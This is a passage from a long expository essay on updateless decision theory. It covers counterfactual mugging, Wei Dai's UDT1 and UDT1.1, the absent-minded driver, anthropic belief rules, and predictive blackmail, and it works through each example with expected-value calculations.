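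A reader of Nesov's post proposed a more everyday version. A lottery van comes by while you are out, with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you with his own $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Many people would pay him, but other readers noted that friendship gives you a reason to repay Bob, and the agent has no such reason to pay the predictor. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to cover a loss.

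The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a card game by Scott Garrabrant that needs no such benefactor. Player A receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. Player B, who can predict A's habits, then states the probability that the card is high. Suppose that A loses the square of that probability in dollars. With a low card, A can show it and lose nothing, whereas hiding it would cost 25 cents. But if A shows every low card, B will know that a hidden card is high, and A will lose a dollar on every high card. Showing low cards therefore costs an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for always hiding the card. Garrabrant prefers this game because the original feels like a trick, while here the player creates the situation by trying to keep a secret.

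### How UDT1 works

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out the algorithm now known as UDT1. In his setup, an AI's decision algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a data string, X, which represents all its memories and sensory input. It has to return an output string, Y. It can't simply run S to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

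Dai asks what would follow if S returned the string Y on input X instead of the string Z. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y and continue from there. He calls these effects computational consequences. Another program might contain a different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S, or only its first bit. If S returned Y on input X, S′ would have to return Y or its first bit. Dai calls this wider class of effects logical consequences, and it includes the forecast of a predictor that models the agent accurately.

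Dai applies this to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, so its designer gives it a list of world programs, ⟨P1, P2, …⟩. Each program has an execution history, which is the complete record of how it runs, written E1 for P1, and so on. The designer also supplies a utility function, U, that ranks whole lists of histories. If what the designer wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

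The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. It receives X.
2. For each possible output Y, it examines the world programs and estimates how they would run if S returned Y on input X. This gives a probability distribution, P_Y, over lists of execution histories.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

**Choose the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)**

U represents the agent's uncertainty about which world program is the real one, using weights that no observation changes. P_Y represents its uncertainty about what the programs would do, which it has because it can't work out every logical consequence of its choice. From the input X, the agent learns which of its possible outputs it is choosing. If a world program never calls S with X, and nothing else in it depends on that output, it will run the same way whatever the agent returns. The agent can ignore such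 a program without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others.

The second step relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai assumes but does not supply, so UDT1 has the same gap as FDT. Dai lists this as an open problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He describes the algorithm as a search through every possible output only for simplicity, and treats expected utility as a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. UDT1 also chooses its output for each input separately, a flaw that led Dai to UDT1.1.

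### Running UDT1 on the mugging

Dai's program for this problem swaps the sides of Nesov's coin, so the predictor asks for money on heads and may give it on tails. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program instead calls a function that predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The AI's utility is the average of its final balances in the two runs. With a perfect predictor, these are:

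| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, as before. Although it has received the input "heads", the AI gives the money because the tails run still makes up half of the average.

Dai says that the AI will pay if its mathematical intuition module links its output to the prediction by "a sufficiently large margin". Let *a* be the probability the module assigns to the predictor forecasting payment if S returns "give $100", and *b* the probability it assigns to the same forecast if S refuses. Giving is then worth $50 + $5,000*a* and refusing is worth $100 + $5,000*b*, so the AI pays if the margin, *a* − *b*, is more than one percentage point. For a predictor with accuracy *p*, *a* is *p* and *b* is 1 − *p*, so the threshold for *p* is again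 50.5%.

But Dai doesn't specify the prediction function, and a different module could reverse the result. If the module treated the prediction as independent of what S returned, *a* would equal *b* and the AI would keep its $100, even though it had not updated on the coin. The fixed weights keep the tails run in the calculation, but the agent also needs a reason to think its choice affects what happens in that run.

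### Getting Bayesian behaviour back

Dai uses an urn example to show that an algorithm that never updates can still learn from experience. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Certainty in the right colour scores 0, a probability of one half scores −1, and smaller probabilities score less. The AI's goal is to maximize its average score over all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can come out.

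Consider what it should say after a single red ball. Exactly half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red, and 806,400 of these have red in second place too, which is four in nine. Let *q* be the AI's output for the history "one red". It affects the score only in the orders that begin with red, where its average contribution is:

**4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)**

This is highest when *q* is 4/9, the same probability that a Bayesian would reach by updating. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so the best output is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and the AI's first three predictions are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8. The AI could also approximate these predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the highest average score.

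The AI ignores orders that begin with white when it chooses *q*, because *q* doesn't affect them. In the mugging, its output on "heads" does affect the tails run, so ignoring that run would change its choice.

### The case for refusing

According to the wiki entry, people generally agree that an agent should commit beforehand to paying if it has the chance, but they disagree about whether an agent that never had that chance should pay.

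Those who would refuse can accept all of the arithmetic, including that an agent disposed to refuse would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. They say this no longer matters because the coin landed tails. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to one box will probably end up rich, whereas here an agent keeps its $100 by acting as if it had made no commitment. One-boxers on LessWrong often appeal to the idea that rational agents should win, and Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

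Refusing looks more attractive the more the predictor asks for. Someone might pay $100 for the sake of consistency but still balk at sacrificing a hand, even if doing so would have saved her life had a coin landed differently. Readers of Nesov's post soon replaced the $100 with the murder of fifteen people. One objected that anybody who seemed to face such a choice would more likely have gone insane, but admitted feeling much less uneasy when imagining a world where everyone was familiar with such predictors.

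The wiki entry attributes a similar observation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that most people say they would pay if they met such a predictor regularly. But if the predictor comes back, paying today may earn $10,000 next time, so even a CDT agent has a reason to pay. People's willingness to pay in repeated encounters is therefore weak evidence about Nesov's single encounter.

### Replies from reflection and from AI design

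In the simplest argument for paying, the agent imagines that the coin had landed the other way. The predictor would then have said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay me," and the agent would have wished it were the sort of agent that pays. Both conversations were equally likely before the toss, so it should want to be that sort of agent, which means paying when asked. The obvious objection is that the conversations are no longer equally likely when the predictor asks for money.

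Abram Demski writes more generally in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. If an agent is offered the chance to change itself today into one that will pay tomorrow, ordinary expected utility theory recommends accepting. A comment on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that an AI able to modify itself would not remain updateful for long.

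This is a good reason to expect capable agents to pay in future muggings, but the agent in Nesov's problem has already heard the result. The arguments on both sides are also somewhat circular. An EDT agent comparing ways of deciding will favour EDT if it judges them by what it will know in each future situation, and a policy that pays if it judges them by what it knows now. Whether reflection favours updatelessness therefore depends on which state of knowledge the agent should judge from, which is what the two sides disagree about.

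A comment on Dai's post suggests that an AI should do what its creator would want. This argument from AI design avoids asking the agent to judge itself. Suppose the creator had enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every input the AI could receive. For the input "the predictor is asking for $100", the creator would enter "pay", because paying had the highest expected utility when the creator wrote the code, and the AI needs no further reason to pay. But this only shows what to build before the coin toss. It doesn't settle what a human should do when nobody designed her for this situation, or what an AI should do if the predictor tossed the coin before anyone built it.

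*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also recommends paying, but as a way of cooperating with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This may make paying easier to accept, since people often honour commitments that no longer benefit them. In Nesov's problem, though, the past self made no plan and never knew about the game.

Some of the disagreement may be verbal. Both sides can agree that it is good to be the kind of agent that pays and still disagree, as they do over Newcomb's problem, about whether to call paying rational. But agreeing on the best disposition doesn't settle whether an agent that lacks it should hand over the money or keep it when the predictor asks.

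Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised a case in which ignoring the other side of the coin costs the agent real money. The wiki entry calls it the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so the case for paying doesn't depend on a future commitment or on a copy of the agent that benefits when the coin lands the other way.

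This counts against the rule that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what it has seen, but it doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's problem. An updateful agent could reason that it would almost certainly make the same choice on both sides, so paying now is a sign, or a logical consequence, of the choice that earns it $10,000 in the actual world. It could then pay in this game without caring about the other side, and still refuse Nesov's predictor. Asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads would weaken this reply, because an agent might then pay on one side and not the other, so it would have to compare whole policies.

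### All-upside and mixed-upside updatelessness

*Two Types of Updatelessness* explains why counterfactual mugging is harder to accept than Parfit's hitchhiker. In what Demski calls all-upside cases, an agent that chooses updatelessly is better off in the same situation in which it chooses. In mixed-upside cases such as Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist.

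Suppose that the hitchhiker's driver never makes a mistake. If the man would refuse to pay, he would not be in town to refuse, so paying is the better policy however likely he thought a rescue was. In the mugging, the agent hears the request whatever it would do, and whether paying was a good gamble depends on the prior. With a perfect predictor, let *h* be the prior probability of heads, the side on which Nesov's predictor gives money. Paying is the better policy when:

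**h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100**

This requires *h* to exceed about 0.99%. An agent that had thought heads less likely than that should refuse to pay, even by updateless reasoning. Demski therefore calls the claim that paying has higher expected value quite subjective.

A reader replied that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. In the reader's view, the difference is that the mugged agent exists whatever it chooses, whereas in an all-upside case a different choice would have ruled out the situation the agent is in. Demski agreed and added that ruling out possible worlds is definitely an improvement in all-upside choices but a gamble in mixed-upside ones. The distinction is less sharp when the predictor is fallible. A driver who is right 99% of the time will rescue one refuser in a hundred, and that man is $100 better off for refusing.

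Demski thinks it plausible that an agent should use different mechanisms for the two kinds of case. It could aim for firm guarantees in all-upside cases, where every gain is its own, and settle for weaker ones in mixed-upside cases, where one possible self loses so that another can gain. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, already secured the gains in all-upside cases without accepting the losses in mixed-upside ones. A person could therefore accept everything in the previous section and still refuse to pay Nesov's predictor.

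### Four motives for acting updatelessly

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny asks what could persuade someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act as if she did. He finds four possible motives, which support paying in different circumstances.

The most cautious is a general commitment. An agent that follows some updateful theory, X, realises that it will face problems it can't foresee, so it decides to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself today, had it known about them. Stastny calls the resulting agent "Son of X". It pays if the predictor tosses the coin next week, but the commitment gives it no reason to pay if the predictor was already asking for money when the agent committed.

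Son of X also keeps some of X's assumptions about what a commitment can influence. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent became updateless, Son of CDT refuses and Son of EDT may pay, for the same reasons as in Meacham's case, where the forecast was made before the agent was born.

An agent might also pay because it cares about worlds other than the one it observes. It might think that the other branch exists somewhere, or simply value what would have happened there. This can justify paying even for an agent "born into" the mugging, as Stastny puts it, if the agent gives enough credence to a world in which it was born into the lucky branch. The motive would not lead an orthodox CDT agent to pay, because that agent would see no way to affect events in the other branch. It is also a strange motive if the "coin" was a mathematical fact, since the other branch is then impossible.

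One can read UDT1 as describing an agent that keeps caring about every world program in proportion to the weight its designer gave it. Dai even suggests that designers should allow by default for the possibility that every mathematical structure exists physically, an idea he takes from Max Tegmark. But one could equally say that the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its present act scores highest on a fixed formula. The agent pays under either description, though someone deciding whether to become such an agent might find only one of them attractive.

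The agent might also suspect that it is the predictor's simulation. Neal's argument for one-boxing then applies, and even a CDT agent has a reason to pay if it cares about the real agent. Stastny notes that this suspicion is hard to reconcile with Nesov's assumption of an honest predictor, because the predictor would be telling a simulated agent that a real coin had landed tails. The predictor might use a simulation too coarse to give the same answer as the agent, or one with different goals, and an agent that wants paperclips gains nothing by helping one that wants staplers.

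Simulation can also give a different answer from updatelessness. Suppose the predictor asks for $101, offers only $100, and runs two simulations to make its forecast. Ex ante, paying loses 50 cents on average, so an updateless agent refuses. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be either simulation or the real agent might calculate:

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

It would then pay, although the policy loses money. The mistake is to count the same reward once for each simulation.

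The remaining motive is dissatisfaction with the alternatives. Stastny thinks the strongest reason for this dissatisfaction comes from anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an agent should infer from its own existence and position. Updateful agents need some theory of this, and certain combinations of anthropic and decision theories make them accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. An agent that never updates on its own existence avoids the problem. But Stastny does not think this establishes UDT, partly because nobody has settled how to formalise it or which prior it should use. He considers the Son of X versions relatively unproblematic, but stresses that they can't justify ignoring anything the agent already knew at the start.

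### Which prior, and from when?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from. A reader can supply them easily because she knows the rules but has not seen a coin land. The agent in the problem learned the rules and the result together, and a few minutes earlier it probably did not believe such a predictor existed. To get $4,950, one has to construct a state of knowledge that the agent was never in, which includes the rules but not the result of the toss.

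The Alignment Forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts UDT with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. A UDT agent pays because it does what it would have committed itself to without any of its observations, while a timeless decision theory agent refuses because it does what it would have committed itself to given everything it has observed.

One difficulty with omitting all observations is that the agent must also consider predictors it doesn't meet. A reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose that the agent will meet one of the two, that both are perfect predictors, and that the probability of meeting No-mega is *q*. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950, and refusing is worth *q* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33%. Another reader objected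 that the agent can ignore No-mega once Nesov's predictor has appeared. A third pointed out that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that information. If its prior makes predictors like No-mega common enough, it should refuse.

A person's actual past isn't an obviously better starting point either. An adult who has left her childhood religion would be unlikely to want to follow the policy that seemed best to her when she believed in it. If she goes back further, to before she had learned anything, it is unclear what she would have expected, or whether she would have known any logic. Strange expectations might make strange policies seem best, and an updateless agent would have to follow those policies even after learning that the expectations were wrong.

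One proposal in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* was to judge policies from the predictor's state of ignorance when it chose the coin. A reply rejected this because the predictor's beliefs may be bad. An agent would not want to give up $10 in the real world for $1 million in a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because the predictor had thought that world probable. The reply favoured using the agent's own prior, since an agent that already follows the policy it judges best from that prior has no reason to change itself. This argument leaves open which point in time the prior should come from.

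Demski sees no clear line between choosing a policy too early, when the agent knows too little to choose well, and too late, when it has already learned what it needed to ignore. The trade-off is especially awkward when the predictor bets on a mathematical fact, which the agent could discover just by thinking. *Open-minded updatelessness* would let an agent specify a new prior when it learns of possibilities it had not thought of.

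For an AI deliberately built to run Dai's algorithm, the relevant date is when the designer writes the code, because that is when the weights on the world programs are fixed. A designer who set the weights before the toss would give each side of the coin one half, and the AI would pay. A designer who already knew that the predictor was going to ask for money, and cared only about the actual world, would give all the weight to the side on which the predictor asks. That AI would keep its $100, even if it ran the same algorithm and received the same request as the first.

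## Copies and the absent-minded driver: choosing a whole policy

Dai at first assumed that the outputs UDT1 chooses separately for each input would together make up the best policy. In 2010 he described a case in which they may not.

Someone has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

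Suppose both copies run UDT1. To evaluate "A", copy 1 has to estimate what the same program would return on input "2" if it returned "A" on input "1". It might estimate that the program would return "A" both times. By symmetry, returning "B" would then mean "B" both times, so copy 1 expects nothing from either option. Or it might estimate that the program would return opposite outputs. Copy 1 then expects $10 from either option, so it has no reason to prefer "B" and can choose "A". But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses "A", so both get nothing.

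UDT1.1 puts the number aside at first and compares complete maps from numbers to options:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps are equally good, so the agent picks whichever comes first on its list, say A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. It looks up its own number only after choosing the map. The other copy goes through the same list and picks the same map, so one copy chooses A, the other chooses B, and each gets $10.

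If the copies choose A with probabilities *x* and *y*, each expects:

**$10 × [x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)]**

When both toss a fair coin, each expects $5, and neither can raise this by changing its own probability alone. The agent has to change both probabilities at once to reach $10.

Some readers thought the puzzle was trivial because a person can easily see what to do. Dai replied that he was asking whether an agent could find the answer from logical correlations alone. Another reader pointed out that some UDT1 agents would succeed, such as one whose mathematical intuition module always predicts that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B. Each copy would then do best by choosing as predicted. A critic called this cheating, because the designer has to solve the problem first and build in the answer.

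### What the copies must share

Dai says the fix is straightforward if every agent already has the same source code and the same preferences. Suppose instead that copy 2's program goes through the list of maps in reverse order. Each copy then picks the map in which it chooses A itself, so both choose A and they get nothing.

In another version, the copies again have identical programs, but the one that chooses A gets $15 and the one that chooses B gets $5. If both copies want to maximise their combined winnings, they still agree on a map and collect $20 in total. If each cares only about its own money, each prefers the map that assigns it A, so both choose A and again get nothing.

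### The absent-minded driver

The numbers allow the two copies to act differently. Without them, the agent must give both the same instructions, although it can instruct them to randomise. Economists had already studied a problem of this kind, in which the "copies" are one forgetful person at two different times.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and a motel lies beyond both (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that this problem has no outside predictor. The two choices are linked only by his poor memory.

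If he can't randomise, he can only plan to exit, which is worth 0, or to continue, which is worth 1. He plans to continue. When he comes to an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting appears to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and he wants to exit. But if he would always exit, he can't have passed an exit already, so this must be the first one and he should continue, which makes the two exits equally likely again.

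Randomising helps him, but it does not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at each exit. In the bar, the plan is worth:

**4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²**

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He therefore plans to leave the highway with probability 1/3 whenever he sees an exit.

A driver with this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. Over many trips, 3/5 of the exits he sees will be first exits, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a 3/5 probability of being at the first. They then let him reconsider *p* for this exit and any later one:

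**3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²**

The first and second brackets are the values of the trip from the first and second exits. The sum is highest at *p* = 1/3. By this calculation, changing from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the driver's expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who always used *p* = 1/3 would average only 1, compared with 4/3 for the original plan.

Once the driver adopts the new plan, he would want to change it too. With *p* = 1/3, he would reach the second exit less often, so he should be 75% confident of being at the first, and *p* = 1/2 would then look best. If he keeps adjusting, he settles at *p* = 4/9, the only plan he would not want to change at an exit. That plan is worth 32/27, about 1.19, so he would gain about 0.15 by committing to his original plan while still in the bar.

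The driver has learned nothing unexpected on the way, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. On an updateless view, his error is to treat his position as settled while he varies the policy that helped determine it. His calculation counts the benefit of turning off at the second exit twice, once from each position, but counts the danger of turning off at the first only once. Piccione and Rubinstein note that standard decision theory assumes states of the world that don't depend on the agent's acts, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

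UDT avoids the problem because the agent never has to ask which exit it has reached. Dai treats the random draw at each exit as an input to the program. Suppose the driver draws one of three cards at each exit, leaves on the red card and continues on the other two. Of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, three take him off at the first exit, two take him home and four take him to the motel. The average payoff is (3 × 0 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 9 = 4/3. Leaving on no cards or on two cards averages 1, and leaving on all three averages 0.

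### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver should reason differently in the bar and on the road, but deny that this leads to inconsistency. They argue that at an exit he controls only what he does at that exit, so he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed, while recognising that he would reason the same way there.

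Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His two acts are then worth:

Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give the same calculation and prove that an optimal plan always passes this test.

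The change in the driver's beliefs still needs explaining, because he had no doubt in the bar about which exit he would reach first. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, examine it with a passenger who has no control over the car, which leaves the highway with probability ½ at each exit. At every exit, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, he thinks the car has a 25% chance of passing both and would refuse a ticket. At an exit, he thinks the chance is 33% and buys one. Buying at every exit earns him $5 on average, because he holds two tickets whenever the car passes both exits. He can therefore reasonably change his beliefs without receiving any new information.

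There are still objections to holding the choice at the other exit fixed. A driver who can't randomise has no stable choice, since he wants to leave if he expects to continue at the other exit and to continue if he expects to leave there. Yet continuing is clearly the better plan when he chooses in the bar. The test can also approve a bad plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a forgetful agent who makes two moves in a row and would gain by changing both moves but not by changing either alone. Dai asked why the driver should not simply remember the plan, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out.

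Replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why a driver should believe that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also imagine a driver who runs a program at each exit to calculate his strategy, and who can then keep the program or replace it with one that continues with a different probability. If the program returns 2/3 and the replacement would use 1/3, the earlier calculation gives an expected payoff of 1.6 for keeping the program and 1.8 for replacing it. An updateful agent that could change itself before a counterfactual mugging would become one that pays, but the driver, who can change his program mid-journey, is led to abandon the best plan.

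Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver should obviously commit to the best plan while still at the bar. But they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, and think more than one way of reasoning at the exit is reasonable.

### Pairing a decision theory with a rule for belief

The driver's indifference depended on the figure of 3/5. Philosophers disagree about how to reach such figures, usually using the Sleeping Beauty problem as their example. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" hold that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third, since one in three awakenings follows heads. "Halfers" hold that the probability should remain one half, since she always knew that she would wake.

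Suppose the driver continues at each exit with probability *p* = 2/3. A thirder weights each exit by the probability of reaching it, so the probability of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. A halfer starts with the probability of each possible trip and divides it equally among the exits reached on that trip, which gives 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

Each rule for belief works with a different decision theory. Rachael Briggs, and later Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studied these pairings. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat two of them as alternatives to choosing the best policy ex ante: EDT with a general form of halving, and CDT with a general form of thirding. In the driver's problem, the four possible pairings lead to these plans:

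| Pairing | Chance of continuing | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with halving | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| CDT with thirding | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| EDT with thirding | 52.8% | 1.275 |
| CDT with halving | 74.3% | 1.316 |

An EDT driver takes his choice at one exit as evidence that he makes the same choice at the other. If he is a halfer, each trip keeps its original probability, so he maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar. An EDT thirder counts a trip past both exits twice and so evaluates the plan incorrectly. A CDT driver evaluates only his choice at the present exit, so he needs to weight that exit as a thirder does. A CDT halfer gives too little weight to the second exit and leaves the highway too seldom.

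Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate the danger of combining CDT with halving, using a bet in a problem like Sleeping Beauty. At each awakening, Beauty may accept a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer using CDT values the bet at ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $1, a gain of 5 cents, and accepts every time. But after tails she wakes twice and loses both times, so her policy loses 45 cents on average. A thirder using CDT refuses the bet. A halfer using EDT also refuses, because she takes accepting now as evidence that she accepts on both awakenings.

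Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a general version of this for "additive" games, in which each awakening contributes separately to the total payoff. In these games, a thirder who uses CDT always maximises her ex ante expected payoff, but a halfer who uses CDT sometimes does not. Conitzer doubts that this settles which beliefs are correct, since an agent can also act strangely for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. The table is another reason for caution, because halving gives the best plan when the driver uses EDT.

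The two successful pairings do not always pick out the best policy. Suppose that two copies without numbers each get $10 if both choose A, $1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A thirder using CDT chooses whichever option it expects the other copy to choose, so the theory allows both the best policy and a much worse one. A halfer using EDT chooses A, because choosing A is evidence that the other copy does too. But even this agent can go wrong when the copies are numbered. If both toss coins for an average of $5, it finds nothing to improve while holding the other copy's strategy fixed.

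### When the other party is not a copy

These results assume that only exact copies of the agent depend on its policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a CDT agent could reach the best policy in other cases by treating the predictor as if it contained copies of the agent.

They begin with Newcomb's problem and a predictor that is only 75% accurate. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. Heads involves one chooser and tails involves two, as in Sleeping Beauty, so a thirder believes she is the simulation with probability one third. By CDT's standard, she gains the following by taking one box:

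1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

One-boxing is also the better policy ex ante, at $750,000 against $251,000.

The dependence can be less simple. In another example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability:

**F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³**

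Theodora would behave like this if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, so she runs six simulations in total. As a thirder, Dorothea therefore assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea rather than one of the six simulations.

Few functions match a set of simulations this exactly. For the rest, Cooper and colleagues develop a more general rule for assigning these beliefs. They prove that if the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy (that is, if the function is differentiable), CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy under this rule. If the behaviour can jump at some exact probability, then in some cases no reasonable rule for assigning beliefs would achieve this.

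An updateful agent can therefore often justify the best policy after the fact, but sometimes only by believing that it is probably a simulation run by someone who in fact runs none. Cooper and colleagues defend such beliefs by arguing that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does. UDT doesn't need these beliefs, but it does need an estimate of how the other party's behaviour depends on the policy. Cooper and colleagues take this dependence as given.

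### Difficulties that remain

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai listed the major problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He also thought philosophers might have paid more attention if UDT's supporters had presented it as evidence of how puzzling decision theory is, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance.

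One problem is that UDT's utility function ranks histories of the whole world, so it cannot express a selfish preference that this copy should benefit and not the other. People do seem to have such preferences, and these preferences are unstable. In the game that pays $15 for A and $5 for B, a selfish person who is about to be copied, and doesn't know which number she will get, expects $10 from either of the good maps. She would gladly bind both copies to one of them, but after the copying, the copy assigned B would want to get out of the commitment.

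UDT also turns disagreements about belief into disagreements about preference. Suppose Beauty states a probability for heads at each awakening, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the side that came up. Her best policy is to say one third if she wants the highest total score over her awakenings, and one half if she wants the highest average score per awakening. An updateless Beauty needs to know which score she cares about, but she needs no view about which probability is the correct belief. Dai asks whether this is the right way to understand the dispute and, if so, where such preferences come from.

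Another difficulty is that UDT agents can do worse than CDT agents in a mixed population. Suppose that 90% of agents follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and that they meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's type. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they all defected, they would get 2, so cooperating is their best policy. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. A UDT agent can't get the same result by defecting, because the other UDT agents would defect too. Dai doesn't say what follows from this, but it is awkward for anyone who recommends UDT because its followers end up better off.

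Dai's list also includes the lack of an account of logical consequences. He notes that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do. Agents may also race to commit first, and he finds game theory between UDT agents in general more confusing than anything a CDT agent faces.

In 2010 he had already raised the problem of agents with different programs and different aims. He saw little hope that logical correlations would produce a fair result between strangers if they could not reliably coordinate two copies that wanted the same thing. He suggested that agents might instead have to specify a fair way to merge their preferences and find a way to get everyone to join in. A reader of his work traced the difficulty to UDT's basic method, which hands each decision to an imagined planner at the start, who calculates expected utility in the ordinary way. Two copies with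 the same code and aims share a planner, but strangers have one each, and those planners can face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

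## Blackmail by someone who can predict the victim

Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would cost a stranger $1,000 if it came out, and she wants $100 to keep it quiet. Exposing him would harm her too, so she makes the threat only if she predicts he will pay. If she threatens him and he refuses, she exposes him.

Let *p* be her accuracy, whichever answer he would give. She threatens a man who would pay with probability *p*. She threatens a man who would refuse only by mistake, with probability 1 − *p*. Ex ante, the two policies cost:

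**Pay: p × $100**

**Refuse: (1 − p) × $1,000**

If the blackmailer's predictions are 99% accurate, paying costs $99 on average and refusing costs $10. Refusing is cheaper when her accuracy *p* satisfies 1,100*p* > 1,000, so *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. At 80% accuracy, refusing costs $200 on average and paying costs $80.

A real blackmailer might make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let *t* be the probability that she threatens a payer and *f* the probability that she threatens a refuser. For a demand of *d* and damage of *D*, refusing is the better policy when:

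**f ÷ t < d ÷ D**

In this example, refusing is better than paying only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as payers. The smaller the demand and the larger the damage, the more accurate her predictions must be for refusing to be better.

### Once the threat has arrived

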